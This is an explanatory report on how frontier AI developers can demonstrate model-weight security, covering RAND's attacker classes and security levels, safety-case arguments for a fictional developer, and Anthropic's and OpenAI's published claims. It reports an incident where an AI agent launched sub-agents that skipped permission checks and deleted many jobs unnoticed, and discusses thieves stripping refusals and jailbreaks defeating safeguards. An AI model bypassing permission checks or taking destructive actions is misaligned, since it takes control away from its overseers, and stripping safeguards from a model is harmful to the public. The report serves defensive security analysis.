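# How a frontier AI developer can show that its model weights are secure

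## What does it mean to say that model weights are protected at a given security level?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, a developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers until the model does well at its task. The result is, in practice, a very large file. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model and alter it, so the weights are an obvious target for anyone who wants what a frontier AI developer has. Frontier developers are companies that build models at or near the limit of what is currently possible.

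A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. The report that supplies most of the vocabulary on this subject, *Securing AI Model Weights* by the US non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, the thief needs the model's architecture (the layout of the network, which the weights themselves may reveal) and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

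Theft also removes most of what makes a model safe to offer to the public. A developer screens requests, watches for misuse and closes abusive accounts on systems it controls, but a stolen copy runs elsewhere. The refusals trained into a model remain in the stolen weights, but a thief can train them away. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could strip the safeguards and redistribute an unconstrained version at scale. The developer also cannot recall the copy. So a developer's argument that its system is acceptably safe because of its safeguards also depends on nobody else having the weights.

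Model weights are hard to protect partly because developers keep many copies of them. Training clusters hold the weights as the model trains, storage systems hold finished versions and backups, and inference servers load the weights to answer users' requests. Researchers need access for their experiments, and copies can end up on staff machines unless the developer forbids it. RAND considered five environments: training, research, internal deployment, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model itself. A developer that secures four of these but neglects the fifth has not protected its weights. Frontier models take up terabytes, which helps the defender a little because a transfer that large is easier to notice or block than a transfer of a few documents.

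### Routes and attackers

RAND based its framework on published literature and interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials, security staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. The team first identified 38 attack vectors, or routes by which someone could get at the weights. It included a vector if it found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public.

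The 38 vectors fall into nine categories. Four belong to ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it entirely. The other five are weaknesses specific to AI systems, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical intrusion, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. Individual vectors range from out-of-date software to a military takeover of the site.

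The experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for how feasible it is for different types of attacker. A score estimates how likely a single operation using that vector is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic defences. An operation counts as a success if it makes real progress towards the weights, even if further steps remain. The experts rated eight vectors as infeasible for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for leading intelligence services, so a company that has planned only for criminals may never have considered them.

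In 2024, RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and gave each class a rough limit on people, time and money. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND follow-up, reprinted the definitions.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
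| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider starts with access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
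| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

These classes rank operations, and one organisation can run operations in several of them. A capable hacker group that launches untargeted attacks across the internet is running an OC2 operation. If the same group spends months on one company, it may be running an OC3 operation. States also operate at more than one level. RAND judged that the top cyber-capable nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. A promise of protection "against state actors" is therefore ambiguous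 until the developer specifies the class.

OC3 is an awkward class because it groups criminal syndicates with disgruntled employees, who may lack a syndicate's money and tools but are already inside, with a badge and a password. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either costs about the same, but it acknowledges that the two defences only partly overlap.

### The five levels

Each attacker class has a matching security level. A system at SL1 can likely thwart OC1 attempts, a system at SL2 can likely thwart most OC2 attempts, and so on. The wording is weaker for SL5, which describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. For each level, RAND also compiled a benchmark, which lists the measures it estimated to be the minimum for such a system and includes those from the levels below.

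The SL1 measures are multifactor authentication, access logs, regular software updates and best-effort encryption of the weights. A competent technology company gets these largely by using modern platforms and cloud providers. At SL2 the developer stores weights only on servers, never on local devices, and keeps the encryption keys in a dedicated management system. It also logs every sensitive interaction, tracks copies across its network and has outside reviewers examine its defences. RAND left insiders out of the threat model for SL2 but warned that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

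SL3 is the first level to address insider threats, so authorised staff no longer handle the weights directly. They work through a narrow software interface that makes the weights hard to copy, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The developer runs an insider threat programme, requires its suppliers to meet its own security standard, and hires an elite external team to attack the system with knowledge of its design. It also needs two independent layers of security, so that the failure of one does not expose the weights.

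SL4 assumes that the attacker has many zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. Software assurances alone are no longer enough at the critical points, so the developer moves important protections into hardware. These include a hardware-enforced limit on how fast data can leave the weight storage, and confidential computing, which protects the weights while a chip is using them. The developer also vets its investors and tries to steal its own weights, both manually and with automated tools. It increases the number of independent security layers to four.

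SL5 has eight security layers, and weights that are not in production use are kept on a network with no outside connection. Everyone who enters is supervised. Hardware and software come from the developer itself or from an extremely reliable source. RAND stated in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would likely require help from the national security community. Work on a dedicated SL5 standard has since begun.

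The follow-up by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applies the same scheme to algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how behind a model, and distinguishes weight security levels from insight security levels. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights, so the claim "we operate at SL4" is incomplete unless the company specifies which asset it means.

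### Why a finished checklist does not establish the level

A security level is easily confused with its benchmark. RAND defined the level by the attacker whom the system would probably stop, whereas the benchmark is a list of measures to take. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the RAND report by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes the benchmarks as "preliminary". RAND itself wrote that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

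The team used the feasibility scores to decide which measures belonged at each level. For each attack vector, it found the weakest class of attacker for whom the vector scored above 1, and put the defence against that vector into the matching level. It then adjusted the lists over several rounds with the experts. The claim that the SL3 list stops OC3 attackers is therefore based on informed expert judgement. The method did not include building a system to the list and having ten professionals attack it for several months.

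The experts converged on the lists of security measures for SL1 and SL2 but differed over details at SL3. Their disagreement about the highest levels was more fundamental. Some thought the SL3 list was sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever present a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, a developer could complete every item on the SL5 list and still not have a system that meets the SL5 definition.

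Even when the list is sound, naming a measure doesn't show how well it is carried out. "Insider threat program" may describe a well-staffed team with good data or a policy document that nobody reads, and RAND itself advised putting mature and effective versions of the measures in place before moving up a level. Strength in one area also does not make up for weakness in another. If a developer has flawless software security and strict limits on access, but a researcher has put an extra copy of the weights on a server that nobody monitors, the copy gives an attacker another way to get them. The developer could implement nearly every measure on the list without finding that copy.

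The benchmarks are more useful for challenging a claim of SL3 than for supporting one. If a developer consistently falls short of the SL3 list, there is good reason to doubt its claim. RAND allowed that an organisation may reach the same goal by different means, so the shortfall doesn't quite refute the claim, but the developer should then explain what those means are.

RAND also attached no number to "likely" in its definitions, and a developer faces more than one attempt. If a system has a 90 percent chance of stopping any single OC4 operation, and five independent operations target it in a year, the chance that it stops all five is about 59 percent. Whether that system "can likely thwart" OC4 attackers therefore depends on whether the phrase refers to one operation or to a year of them. RAND's analysis of state attackers also mostly assumes a foreign government that works in secret. A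 developer whose own government is willing to use its powers at home has a much harder problem than the levels imply.

### Safety cases and an opponent who adapts

If a checklist is not enough, the developer needs an argument, and the usual form is a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written them. The developer makes a top-level claim, such as "no OC3 attacker is likely to steal this model's weights from these sites during the next year", and supports it with audit reports, test results and access logs. The argument explains why this evidence, if it is sound, gives good reason to believe the claim. A list of measures leaves out this explanation. For an AI developer, the claim about weights is usually part of a larger case about the whole system.

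Safety cases come from fields where hazards are mostly not deliberate. An engineer can measure how often valves of a given type fail from corrosion, assume that next year will resemble last year, and calculate a failure rate. A thief, by contrast, studies the valves, picks the worst one and comes back with a better tool. RAND quoted the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that with a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The attack surface is everything that an attacker can reach and interact with. Dowd means that someone with enough time will find a flaw somewhere in it, so the particular flaw hardly matters.

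As a result, several common methods of safety engineering become unreliable, including redundancy. If two pumps each fail one time in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, they fail together one time in ten thousand. The same calculation applies to two layers of security only if they share nothing that an attacker could exploit, and an attacker will look for a shared weakness, such as an administrator who holds the passwords to both. RAND's demand for independent layers is therefore harder to meet, and to demonstrate, than the number of layers suggests.

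Cost estimates mislead in a similar way. A suitable flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already owns the flaw and has used it elsewhere can use it again for far less. A defender who assumes that few attackers would pay the full price can therefore underestimate the threat. RAND also assumed that capable attackers have methods that no defender has yet heard of. Unlike a safety case for a bridge, which can try to list every load the bridge will bear, a security case therefore has to address attack routes that its writers have not identified.

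### The public record of theft

There are few public cases of leaked frontier weights. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cited a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Meta had been sharing its model with outside researchers on request, so that case is better evidence about what happens to copies held by others than about whether anyone can break into a developer's own systems.

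Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which had guidance from over 100 experts, that they knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is consistent with RAND's count if "theft" excludes a leak by someone with legitimate access.

A lack of known thefts offers some reassurance about criminals, who would probably try to sell a stolen model or boast about it, but much less about states. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner sees nothing missing. According to RAND, most advanced persistent threats, the long covert intrusions typical of state attackers, go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

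The December 2025 statement also now needs a qualification. In October 2026 intruders twice breached Fireworks AI, which runs and customises models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, attributes the first breach to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. The company found that this breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the company's notice, says more specifically that the intruders accessed unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers.

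Weights have thus been involved in a confirmed criminal breach, though the accounts leave it unclear whether the intruders took usable copies, and none mentions a finished frontier model among the losses. Both routes were ordinary. The first breach began with internal Fireworks credentials. In the second, Greig reports, the intruders compromised an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines and from there reached customer data. For customers with unfinished models on Fireworks' systems, the exposed copy was held by a supplier.

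## What would the security argument in a safety case look like?

To illustrate such an argument, we can write one for Larkfield, a fictional developer that has one frontier model and wants to claim SL3 for it. Larkfield's figures are also invented, but its security measures come mostly from the SL3 benchmark that RAND compiled.

### The top claim

Larkfield's first draft is "we protect our weights at SL3". An outsider could not say what would make that sentence false, so the company tries again:

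*The probability that OC3 attackers obtain a usable copy of our model's weights during 2027, from our training cluster, our research servers or our cloud provider's two data centres, is below 1 percent.*

"Usable" is the hardest word to define, because a thief does not need the whole file. RAND noted that a model still performs decently with each weight cut to 4 bits, and that for some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It advised developers to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its size in memory. Larkfield therefore counts the loss of a tenth of the file as a theft.

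The claim doesn't cover distillation, in which someone trains an imitation on the model's answers, although RAND lists it as an attack vector. It also doesn't cover the techniques behind the model, for which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made a separate list of 44 vectors. Both omissions are defensible as long as Larkfield states them, since a reader who sees only "SL3" might assume that the claim covers both.

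The list of sites is also a commitment. Before giving a customer or a government tester its own copy, Larkfield has to revise the claim, which would otherwise no longer cover all the weights. The 1 percent applies to all OC3 operations during the year combined, because one successful operation is enough to steal the weights. Larkfield derived that figure from the harm the model could do without its safeguards, a calculation that belongs with the misuse argument further on.

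### Five sub-claims

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out its argument about cyber risk in a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A broad claim is split into narrower ones until each is specific enough for a document or test result to support it, and an argument explains each step. The template also records defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false even though its evidence is sound. Larkfield's version has five sub-claims, shown here with one piece of evidence and one defeater each.

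| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Copies: Larkfield knows where every copy of the weights is | A register of approved copies that matches a weekly scan of company storage | A researcher made a compressed copy that the scan does not recognise |
| Vectors: Larkfield blocks every attack vector open to OC3 attackers, or detects its use in time | A table that pairs each vector on RAND's list with a control and a response time | The attackers use a vector that is not on the list |
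| Controls: the controls work as designed | A report from an outside team that attacked the system for three months | One administrator account can switch off both security layers |
| Suppliers: suppliers with access meet the same standard | An auditor's attestation for the cloud provider | The attestation leaves out a subcontractor that services the machines |
| Other attackers: attackers outside the scope add only tolerable risk | An outside assessment of which states want the model | A state becomes interested after the model's release |

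Splitting a claim in this way adds a further claim, that the parts cover the whole. Goemans and colleagues attach it to their diagram as a side-claim that nothing major is missing and that risks that are acceptable individually are still acceptable when added together. The second part is easy to overlook. If Larkfield allows each of 30 vectors a 0.1 percent chance of success over the year, the total comes to about 3 percent, three times the limit in the top claim.

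The top claim does not strictly depend on the sub-claim about other attackers, as it does on the rest. It concerns only OC3 attackers, so it could be true even if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights. But the wider safety case requires that nobody steal them, so Larkfield has to explain why it may set the stronger attackers aside.

### Where the argument is weakest

The sub-claim about copies is the most fragile, because a single exception defeats everything else. RAND's SL3 measures help by requiring the developer to keep the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, allow at most 20 people to copy them, and have several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy. But these rules govern copies that staff make through the proper channel, and the defeater concerns a copy that someone made another way, perhaps before the rules existed. *Security*,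 an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that researchers' own hardware and laptops sometimes still hold weights.

A clean scan shows only that the scanner found nothing in the places it searched. A scanner that recognises the weights by file size or digital fingerprint will miss a compressed copy. Larkfield can measure this weakness by hiding dummy copies in various formats around its network and counting how many the scan finds. This gives a detection rate only for the kinds of copy Larkfield thought to test. That is much better evidence than an untested scan, but it doesn't show that the scan would find every copy.

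The sub-claim about vectors has a similar gap. Larkfield would like its claim to cover everything that ten professionals might try, but nobody can check that, so the claim covers RAND's list instead. Goemans and colleagues call this substitution, and it works only if the substitute represents the original well. Excluding the eight vectors that only stronger attackers can use, Larkfield has at most 30 on the list to address. However, RAND said the list was not exhaustive and warned that the feasibility of some vectors could change substantially, so a score from 2024 is weak evidence about 2027.

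Larkfield cannot inspect attack vectors it doesn't know about, but thieves still have to move a lot of data out, however they get in. An egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave a protected network, therefore offers some defence even against a vector that nobody listed.

As an example of this defence, RAND suggested that each approved researcher might have a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month, with a hard limit of perhaps 50 such accounts. Suppose Larkfield's model takes up 1 terabyte, so that a theft means the loss of 100 gigabytes. One rogue researcher would need more than eight years to take that much. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months, and an OC3 operation can last longer than that. Larkfield can thus show that it would have ample time to catch a lone insider, but it would have only weeks to notice an attacker who had captured the account system.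 Even this assumes that the limit holds, and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits are effective.

An attacker who captures the account system also threatens the sub-claim about controls. Suppose each of the two layers that SL3 calls for fails against one OC3 operation in 20. If the failures are unrelated, both layers fail against one operation in 400. Now suppose one operation in 50 captures an administrator account that can switch off both. The combined failure rate rises to about one in 44, and a third layer under the same administrator would barely improve it. An outside team may miss this problem if it tests the layers separately. Larkfield therefore needs evidence about what the layers share, such as administrators and underlying software.

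Larkfield's sub-claim about its suppliers depends on evidence about systems that Larkfield does not run. An auditor's attestation supports this sub-claim only for the systems and dates the attestation covers.

A recent incident shows how a supplier can open a path that the developer is not monitoring. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model, and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, after the path had been open for several weeks. It closed the path that day and contained the incident within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. The incident is good evidence that Anthropic responds quickly, but it gives little evidence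 that Anthropic can detect such access by itself. Larkfield would need both abilities to keep its promise to detect an attack "in time".

Larkfield can hardly argue that attackers outside the scope would fail, because Bengio and colleagues cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. It has to argue instead that they will not try, or that the harm would be limited because a state that stole the model would probably keep it to itself. For the wider safety case, this is probably the weakest part of the argument, because both claims depend on a judgement about other people's intentions, which may change as soon as the model turns out to be unusually good.

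### How the misuse argument depends on weight security

Some arguments about misuse depend little on weight security. If a model can't help anyone build a weapon, stealing it gives a thief little help with weapons. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this an inability safety case. Weight security matters most in what the paper calls a control safety case, in which the model has dangerous capabilities and the developer relies on measures that keep people from using them.

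Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked through a case of this kind in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Half of the team came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Their hypothetical developer has an assistant that could help someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm. The developer pays a red team to get harmful answers past the safeguards and records how long this takes.

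The measured times go into a risk model. Suppose a novice needs answers to *r* requests and can use *Q* answers a day. Without safeguards, the work takes *r/Q* days. Evading the safeguards adds *E(r)* days. The model assumes that someone who spends *r/Q + E(r)* days with the guarded assistant has the same chance of success as someone who spends *r/Q* days with the unguarded one. As *E(r)* grows, more novices give up before they succeed, and the expected harm falls. The developer releases the assistant only if the expected harm stays below a threshold *T*.

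Theft can reduce *E(r)* to zero, because a thief can run the model without the example's classifiers, account bans and daily patches, and can remove its trained refusals. Even if no novice could steal the model, an OC3 group could steal it and post it online, which would give every novice in the risk model the unguarded version.

Clymer and colleagues address this problem in one of their three main sub-claims, that the safeguards will stay in place, or improve, for as long as the developer offers the assistant. They support it with the developer's procedural commitments and a single statement that no outsider "seems likely to be motivated and capable of removing safeguards". That statement is reasonable in an example about testing safeguards, but a real developer with a valuable model would have to replace it with something like Larkfield's whole argument.

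Theft also takes away the developer's way to bring the risk back down. In the example, the developer has one month to respond when its estimate of the risk approaches the threshold, and as a last resort it can restrict access to the assistant. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for any request, suddenly appearing. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so responding within a month was soon enough. The risk from a stolen model might rise similarly, because the simulation assumes that failed safeguards make the model equivalent to an unguarded one. But restricting access to the assistant would not affect the stolen copy, so the risk would keep rising to the unguarded level and stay there.

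Larkfield's figure of 1 percent comes from assuming that the expected harm is half of *T* with the safeguards and 50 times *T* without them. If *p* is the probability of theft, the expected harm is *(1 − p) × 0.5T + p × 50T*, which stays below *T* only if *p* is below about 1 percent. For a model that would cause 500 times *T* without safeguards, the limit drops to about 0.1 percent, and Larkfield might need a higher security level. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that every theft happens on the first day of the year and gives the model to everyone the safeguards would have stopped. It sets a target for *p* but does not establish whether anyone can show that the real figure is that low.

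Arguments about a model's own misbehaviour also depend on weight security. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) points out that control arguments assume the control measures are always running, and it names theft of the weights, or of the insights needed to rebuild the system, as a major way that assumption could fail. Published risk assessments already link weight security to other risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk that its models help people produce known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and it includes controls against weight theft among the protections for its more capable models, so accepting the rating also means accepting a judgement about theft.

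### Would established safety engineering do better?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, published in March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York accept that safety cases could help with frontier AI, but argue that AI researchers use the name of an established method while neglecting much of its content. Larkfield's case is a convenient test of this criticism.

Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI researchers have mostly written arguments for releasing a model that already exists. In established practice, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of decisions that engineers made throughout development, and successful tests are only one part of the argument for their safety.

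The complaint applies to Larkfield, which began its case after training had finished. It now has to search for stray copies from months when nobody kept a register. If it had started earlier, it could have built research tools that never give staff direct access to the weights. Feakins and colleagues put eliminating a hazard ahead of reducing it. Such tools would have let Larkfield argue that staff had no means of making a copy, which is a much stronger claim than that it searched and found none.

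They also object to cases that attach evidence directly to a claim without an argument in between. One of their examples is a claim about novel cyberattacks in the template by Goemans and colleagues. The template's text does explain why it relies on monitoring for attacks that nobody can foresee, so the fault lies partly in the diagram. Larkfield's table has the same fault and no such explanation. To support a claim about a whole year of OC3 operations with three months of attacks by one outside team, Larkfield would have to argue that the team was at least as skilled and well funded as an OC3 group, that it attacked the system now in use, and that little has changed since. Once the company writes this down, a reviewer can see that the last part may be false within weeks, because developers change their software all the time.

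Two of the paper's remedies would also improve Larkfield's case. One is a risk owner, a named person who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This suits the sub-claim about other attackers. Larkfield has no evidence that could settle whether a state will try to steal the model, so somebody has to accept that risk, and reviewers should know who did.

The other remedy is the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this rule, Larkfield would have to keep adding measures even after reaching 1 percent, until the cost of the next one was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For example, RAND's experts disagreed about whether developers need to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, but Larkfield would at least have to record why it stopped at 50. The rule is harder to apply to theft than to accidents because it requires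 an estimate of how much each measure helps, and blocking one attack vector may achieve very little if thieves switch to another.

The criticism is less convincing about how safety relates to security. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, and say a "national security safety case" would surprise safety engineers. Larkfield cannot keep the two separate, because its misuse argument fails if the weights are stolen. The paper's worked example covers deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims, and help with weapons of mass destruction, but not theft.

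The paper also recommends a hazard log, a running record of known hazards and what the organisation is doing about each. If Larkfield had kept one from the first day of training, it could have recorded each copy of the weights when it was made, which would have made the sub-claim about copies far easier to support. The log would help less with the sub-claim about vectors, because it can only include hazards that someone has already identified.

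## What do developers claim about weight security, and what must they show?

Real developers are much less specific than Larkfield. Anthropic says which attackers it expects to stop and which it doesn't. OpenAI lists its security measures without naming an outside attacker. Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels but doesn't report which ones the company has reached.

Most of these claims appear in frontier safety policies, documents that explain how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later listed twelve companies that had published one. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which describe the protections it has in place rather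 than the ones it plans.

### Anthropic's claim and its exclusions

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had built a security program to protect the weights of its more capable models against "most non-state attackers", such as cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic calls these protections ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. It defines ASL-3 by its own list of attackers, and the level is distinct from RAND's similarly named SL3.

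The report puts three groups out of scope. The first is state-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new attack chains or by compromising an insider. The second is about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build zero-day attacks. The third is "sophisticated insiders".

A footnote defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or who can request access for a limited time. At Larkfield, all 50 researchers with approved accounts would be sophisticated insiders, however little they knew about breaking into computers. The claim would still cover a recruiter who tried to reach the weights from an office laptop. Another appendix lists sophisticated insiders and insiders with persistent access as if they were separate groups, so it is not entirely clear how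 to classify someone who must request access each time.

The two appendices also differ on which state attackers the protections cover. One excludes only state programs that specifically target Anthropic, which suggests that the protections should hold against a state group scanning the whole internet for weak targets. The other limits the scope to non-state actors and unsophisticated insiders, which excludes such a group. RAND avoided this problem by ranking operations instead of organisations.

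Anthropic's claim comes close to SL3, which is also aimed at criminal syndicates, for attackers from outside the company. It falls well short of SL3 for insiders, because OC3 includes an employee who starts with access and Anthropic's claim excludes such employees.

As evidence, Anthropic lists ten controls and six categories of attack that it has considered. It also says it has "attempted to broadly align" the program with outside standards, including SOC 2 Type 2, under which an auditor reports on how controls operated over a period, and ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. That statement includes no auditor's findings. The appendix gives no test results either, so it is better evidence that the controls exist than that they would stop a criminal group. Anthropic's earlier policies specified which controls ASL-3 required, but the company dropped those lists because it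 found them too rigid. That was reasonable, since completing a checklist proves little, but it removed a fixed standard that outsiders could have held the company to.

### What the August report added

Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page document, in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report by the security blog ai.rud.is, the company kept sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel zero-day chains out of scope. It added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets the higher bar of defending against them.

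The part of that statement about Anthropic's own systems is credible, because Anthropic knows them well and gains nothing by admitting a weakness in them. Anthropic knows much less about OpenAI's and Google's systems, so the part about other developers is a competitor's opinion, although it fits RAND's judgement in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

Anthropic also gave three reasons to expect that securing its weights will get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies in quality, and attackers' abilities are growing faster than defences mature. The third reason is that as Anthropic checks its customers more strictly and makes its models harder to imitate, people who want an unguarded model have fewer other ways to get one, so stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. Improving one part of a safety case can therefore make the part about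 theft harder to support.

The exclusion for zero-days may also come to apply to more attackers without any change in its wording. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model, if suitably equipped, can find zero-days in many hardened systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human direction. Anthropic's estimate that about ten non-state groups have zero-day attacks dates from February. If criminals get access to models like Astra, many more groups will have such attacks, and a promise to stop "most" non-state attackers will either cover fewer of them or stop being true.

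The August report again lists ten controls, but ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. In February, Anthropic marked a redaction on only one control, the rule that a second employee must approve access. The number may have risen because Anthropic found more weaknesses or because it described them more frankly in the full version. Readers of the public version know that most of the controls have caveats but can't tell which ones to trust less.

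One incident in the report bears on whether Anthropic would notice a theft. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents, and the company found out because the jobs were gone. A theft of weights would not be revealed that way, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The incident shows that a well-described monitoring system can miss activity on a sensitive cluster. It doesn't refute the claim about theft, because the monitoring of AI agents is separate from the logging of access to weights. In its earlier risk report on the model Mythos Preview, Anthropic had already acknowledged errors in its processes, including those for security.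 It did not think the errors posed significant risks for that model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

### What Anthropic thinks would be enough

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets a higher standard than the one claimed in the risk reports. For each capability threshold, it gives the company's plan alongside a recommendation for the whole industry.

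The lowest threshold is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. The policy recommends precautions against opportunistic theft of such a model, and Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but does not guarantee it. The next threshold is a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. The policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for this model, but Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. The policy also recommends roughly SL4 security for a model that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic plans ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, but it no longer commits to reaching the recommended level unless its competitors do.

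The recommendation for automated research requires more security than SL4 provides. It calls for a strong argument that stealing the weights would not make any team, even one backed by a top-tier state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. SL4 protects only against such states' standard operations, and a state might mount an OC5 operation to steal a model that can replace a company's researchers. A developer at SL4 could make the argument only if the most capable states had joined a credible safety regime, in which case they would no longer count as threats to each other's weights under Anthropic's policy.

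The policy gives more guidance on what form the proof should take. At each threshold, developers should make "a strong argument", which will probably need to include specific measures. Such an argument would be close to a safety case. Anthropic's own February appendix on weight security doesn't meet this standard, because it lists controls and attackers without explaining why the controls would stop those attackers.

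### OpenAI's measures

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company meets Californian and European rules. OpenAI encrypts its weights in storage and in transit, requires more than one person to approve access, logs that access, and limits the rate at which staff can use interfaces to the weights. It screens and trains employees and contractors, and monitors for unusual activity. Its models run in isolated environments that let little data out by default.

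OpenAI's framework does not specify which attackers these measures should stop. It includes insiders as a category but sets no limit on their skill or access, and it names neither a class of outside attacker nor a security level. This commits OpenAI to very little in practice, although a reader could take it as a broader promise than Anthropic's because it excludes nobody. If a foreign intelligence service stole both companies' weights, Anthropic could point to its stated exclusion of such attackers, but nobody could say whether OpenAI's claim was false.

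OpenAI offers somewhat more evidence than Anthropic did in February. It says it has SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification, and uses red teaming and penetration tests, in which authorised testers try to break its defences. It adds that independent assessments "validate effectiveness". How much these assessments show depends on which attackers they represent, but the framework gives neither the results nor the testers' resources. If a team tried for two weeks and failed to get in, that would be much better evidence of security against OC2 attackers than against OC3 attackers.

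OpenAI's older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for its cybersecurity abilities. Weight security therefore matters for a Critical model even before it has any customers.

OpenAI has since begun to use the language of safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called them an "aspirational north star" and gave early guidelines on technical safeguards, daily operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents, in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November, with sections on containing models during research, monitoring them inside the company and preventing misuse after release. Neither document has a heading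 about the theft of weights.

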